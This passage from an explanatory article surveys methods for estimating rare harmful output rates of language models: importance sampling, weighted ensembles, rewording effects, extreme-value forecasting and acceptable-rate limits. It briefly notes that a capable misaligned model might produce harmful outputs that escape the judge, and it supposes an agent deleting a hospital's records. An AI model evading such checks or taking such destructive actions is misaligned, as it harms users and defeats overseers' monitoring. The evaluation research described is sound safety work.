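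The limit applies only to the prompts that developers sampled from, so if they collect 3,000 replies to one question, they learn only about that question. To learn about the average over all users, they can instead collect one reply to each of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use. The limit also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge notices only half of them, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 500 after 3,000 clean verdicts.

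### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first took one greedy answer to each request, meaning that the model always picked its most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, and a judge model marked the harmful ones. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

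| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at up to about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests beyond that.

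Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. But false alarms at that rate would have affected Olmo-3-7B too, so they probably explain only a small part of the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and it still says little about rates below one in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a proposal model, which fails more often than the policy, and then corrects for the difference. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ is the policy and $q$ is the proposal model, then

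$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Averaging over $q$ weights each term by $q(y \mid x)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the policy's failure rate. The ratio is easy to compute because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token. The formula holds only if the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the policy can.

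Suppose the policy answers the parent's question about the painkiller with a particular fatal reply once in 100,000 times, and the proposal model gives that reply 20% of the time. Each fatal sample has a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. Among 500 samples from the proposal model, about 100 are fatal, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00005/500, or 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would take about 12.5 million replies to be as accurate.

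In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because harmful replies take many forms and no proposal model makes them all more common by the same factor. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate harm rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time. They also measured how often models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless questions, and the reduction was larger for the rarer behaviour.

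The study checked its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it could not confirm very low rates. For one request to Phi-4, it estimates a harm rate of five in a trillion, which the experiment could not distinguish from one in a million.

### When the proposal model misses a kind of failure

Suppose the policy also states the fatal dose in grams instead of milligrams, again once in 100,000 replies, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000. If the proposal model gives the dose in grams only once in a million replies, 1,999 out of 2,000 tests with 500 samples will not include that error. Those tests give closely matching estimates of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the remaining test, the single reply in grams has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 2%, a thousand times too high.

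Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that covers both examples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal model's outputs that are failures. The number $\chi^2$ is zero if the proposal model produces each failure in the same proportion as the policy, and grows as the proportions diverge. With only the milligram reply, $r$ is 0.2 and $\chi^2$ is zero, which gives the error of 9%. With both replies, $\chi^2$ is about 50,000 and the typical error is 22 times the true rate. Developers can't rely on the samples to reveal this large error, because the failures that would reveal it are missing from the samples.

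Yang and colleagues train the proposal model to fail more often while limiting how unevenly it does so. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as particular tokens appearing in the output. They used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For tested events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the proposal model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average.

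A factor of 16 is better than no information, but simple token events are easier to search for than fatal advice. The training also needs a signal that points towards the failure before any has occurred. If that signal doesn't detect some kinds of failure, the proposal model may miss them too.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) instead adapts sampling methods from statistical physics. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

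### Giving more samples to suspicious replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does without a proposal model. Its method samples only from the policy but devotes more of the samples to replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose the policy starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and after a few words ten of them look suspicious. The method copies these at random until there are 500, which share the original ten's total weight of 0.01. It thins the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. The policy then continues all 1,000 replies, and the process repeats at later checkpoints. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure. It is right on average under any rule for picking suspicious replies, but a poor rule makes it very noisy.

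The judge's score is a poor guide early in a reply, when there is little text to judge. In a test with a small story-writing model, using that score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Grouping replies by the model's internal state at first, and by the score later, was about twice as efficient. The average over 40 runs was close to the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, but the spread between runs was larger than the rate, so a single run could be far off. The reference rate is also uncertain because it is based on about 13 failures in a million samples.

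Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories, Liu and colleagues' estimates were off by 14–26% and the importance-sampling estimates by 31–129%. But the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that ordinary sampling with the same budget should do about as well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rare failures.

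The new method's advantage is clearer when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. They then estimated the new rate from their old samples. Two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposal models had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The best versions of the new method were off by 1–2%.

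### How much the wording matters

An estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700 with the worst rewording.

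The highest of 25 noisy estimates is probably too high, so the researchers checked with ordinary sampling. They took 100 samples for each of 100 requests. With the original wording, 11% of the requests drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

The parent's question has the same problem. If 24 of 25 equally common wordings lead to a fatal reply once in a billion times and the other does so once in 1,000, the average rate is 1 in 25,000. A developer who tested only one wording would probably pick one of the 24 and underestimate the average by a factor of 40,000.

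### Estimating over prompts instead of replies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, treat the prompt as the source of chance. Their model $M$ always gives its most probable next token, so the same prompt always leads to the same output. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of prompts and $C$ is 1 if the output has the property of interest. In the experiments, the property was that the model output a particular token.

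There are two approaches to estimating how often a model outputs the target token. Importance sampling over prompts searches for prompts that lead to the token, then adjusts the estimate because the search makes such prompts overrepresented. Activation extrapolation needs no example of the failure. It records the model's internal states on ordinary prompts and estimates how often such states would lead to the token. The better version splits each state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so 65,536 real states yield about four billion artificial ones. This is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

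The tests used models with one, two and four layers and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers established the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion prompts. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both did better than ordinary sampling with the same budget.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model scrambled its input like a cryptographic hash function, nobody could find a prompt that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would give the right probability. Developers might also train a model to lower the estimated probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the prompts found. Training with activation extrapolation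 instead could reduce failures that no search has found.

The prompts in these experiments were random sequences of tokens, far from what users write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies whole replies and needs no access to the model's internals, but its prompts are also artificial. The method defines a series of increasingly severe levels leading up to the failure and estimates how often prompts that reach one level also reach the next. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, and a tenth of the prompts at each level reach the next, the sixth level has a probability of one in a million, yet no step requires estimating a probability below one in ten. The researchers used the method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long or repetitive replies. The results varied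 substantially with the prompt distribution, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Realistic prompts alone don't solve the problem. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often models misbehave in conversations like those of real users, loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

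To compare methods, researchers need a measure of error that works for tiny probabilities. Squared error does not, because an estimate of one in 100,000 for an event with a probability of one in a billion has a negligible squared error but is 10,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

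The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but developers would not know those probabilities in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss:

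$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-a}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $a$ sets how much more heavily the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $a = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting $a = 1.5$ penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. The loss is proper, so a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting its best estimate.

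Which method did better depended on $a$. At $a = 1.5$, Parulekar and Liu's method, which also works with internal states, was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer model. At $a = 2$, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake for catastrophic outputs, so a developer might reasonably prefer the less accurate method. Parulekar and Liu stress that neither kind of estimate certifies that a model is safe.

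### Forecasting from a small test set

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know what will happen with 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability of each tested prompt and extrapolate from the highest ones. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values in a sample approximately follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel type, describes the highest values of $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is a prompt's failure probability. In that case, for large $n$,

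$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx c + d\,\log n$$

The method fits $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 fails more than about 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 fails more than about 1.7% of the time.

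The forecast can then estimate how bad the worst prompt will be or how many prompts will fail regularly. It also gives the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one reply, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. This chance can be high even if every prompt is individually low-risk. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

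Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong.

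Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that counted any reply with a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. A developer who extrapolates from 1,000 prompts to a billion has to assume that the same line continues for three orders of magnitude beyond what was tested, and that users' prompts resemble the tested ones.

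Angell and colleagues replace the single sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any harmful reply. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of tested prompts exceed $\tau$, for example, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. The researchers tested the formula on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to forecast the rest, and it predicted the results well. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets. If no tested prompt exceeds $\tau$, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new prompts, so forecasting beyond the worst tested prompt still requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

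### What the estimates leave out

All these methods count what a judge labels as harm. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate is then about 101 in a million, and 99% of the reported failures are false alarms. People can remove false alarms by checking the flagged replies, but to find a fatal dose that the judge missed, they would have to read the replies it did not flag. If the judge never detects a fatal dose in unfamiliar units, the estimated rate for that failure is zero no matter how many samples developers take. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

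The estimates also cover only the prompts that developers sampled. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks a kind of question on which the policy fails one time in ten. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of containing no question of that kind. New users, new uses and attackers who adapt can make such questions more common after the test. Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that do not reason before answering, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps can fail in ways that no single reply shows.

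Developers also cannot estimate the rate of a catastrophe that nobody has defined. If they test for dangerous medical advice, they learn nothing about whether an agent will delete a hospital's records. Keeping the ordinary samples helps a little, because developers can relabel them after discovering a new kind of harm.

### Setting an acceptable rate

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so developers who would accept an expected $K$ failures in $N$ uses need a rate of at most $K/N$. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Liu and colleagues, so an expected one failure a year would require a rate of about one in 900 billion.

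If a model averages one failure a year, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a failure rate 100 times lower. Testing before release can't establish rates this low, even if it finds no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the model will average at most one failure a year takes as many samples as the model would produce in three years of use.

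A separate limit for each kind of harm is more practical, because it depends only on the uses where that harm can occur. If parents ask 10,000 questions a day about doses, and developers accept an expected 0.01 fatal replies a year, the limit is about one fatal reply per 365 million answers. A filter that blocks 99% of fatal replies would relax the policy's limit to one in 3.65 million. But a filter that misses the same kinds of failure as the judge might block far fewer of the failures that remain after training.

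Developers should compare the limit with the highest rate that is plausible given the evidence, rather than with the best estimate. An estimate that could be too low by a factor of 16, as in Yang and colleagues' tests on very rare events, would have to be below about one in 58 million to meet a limit of one in 3.65 million.
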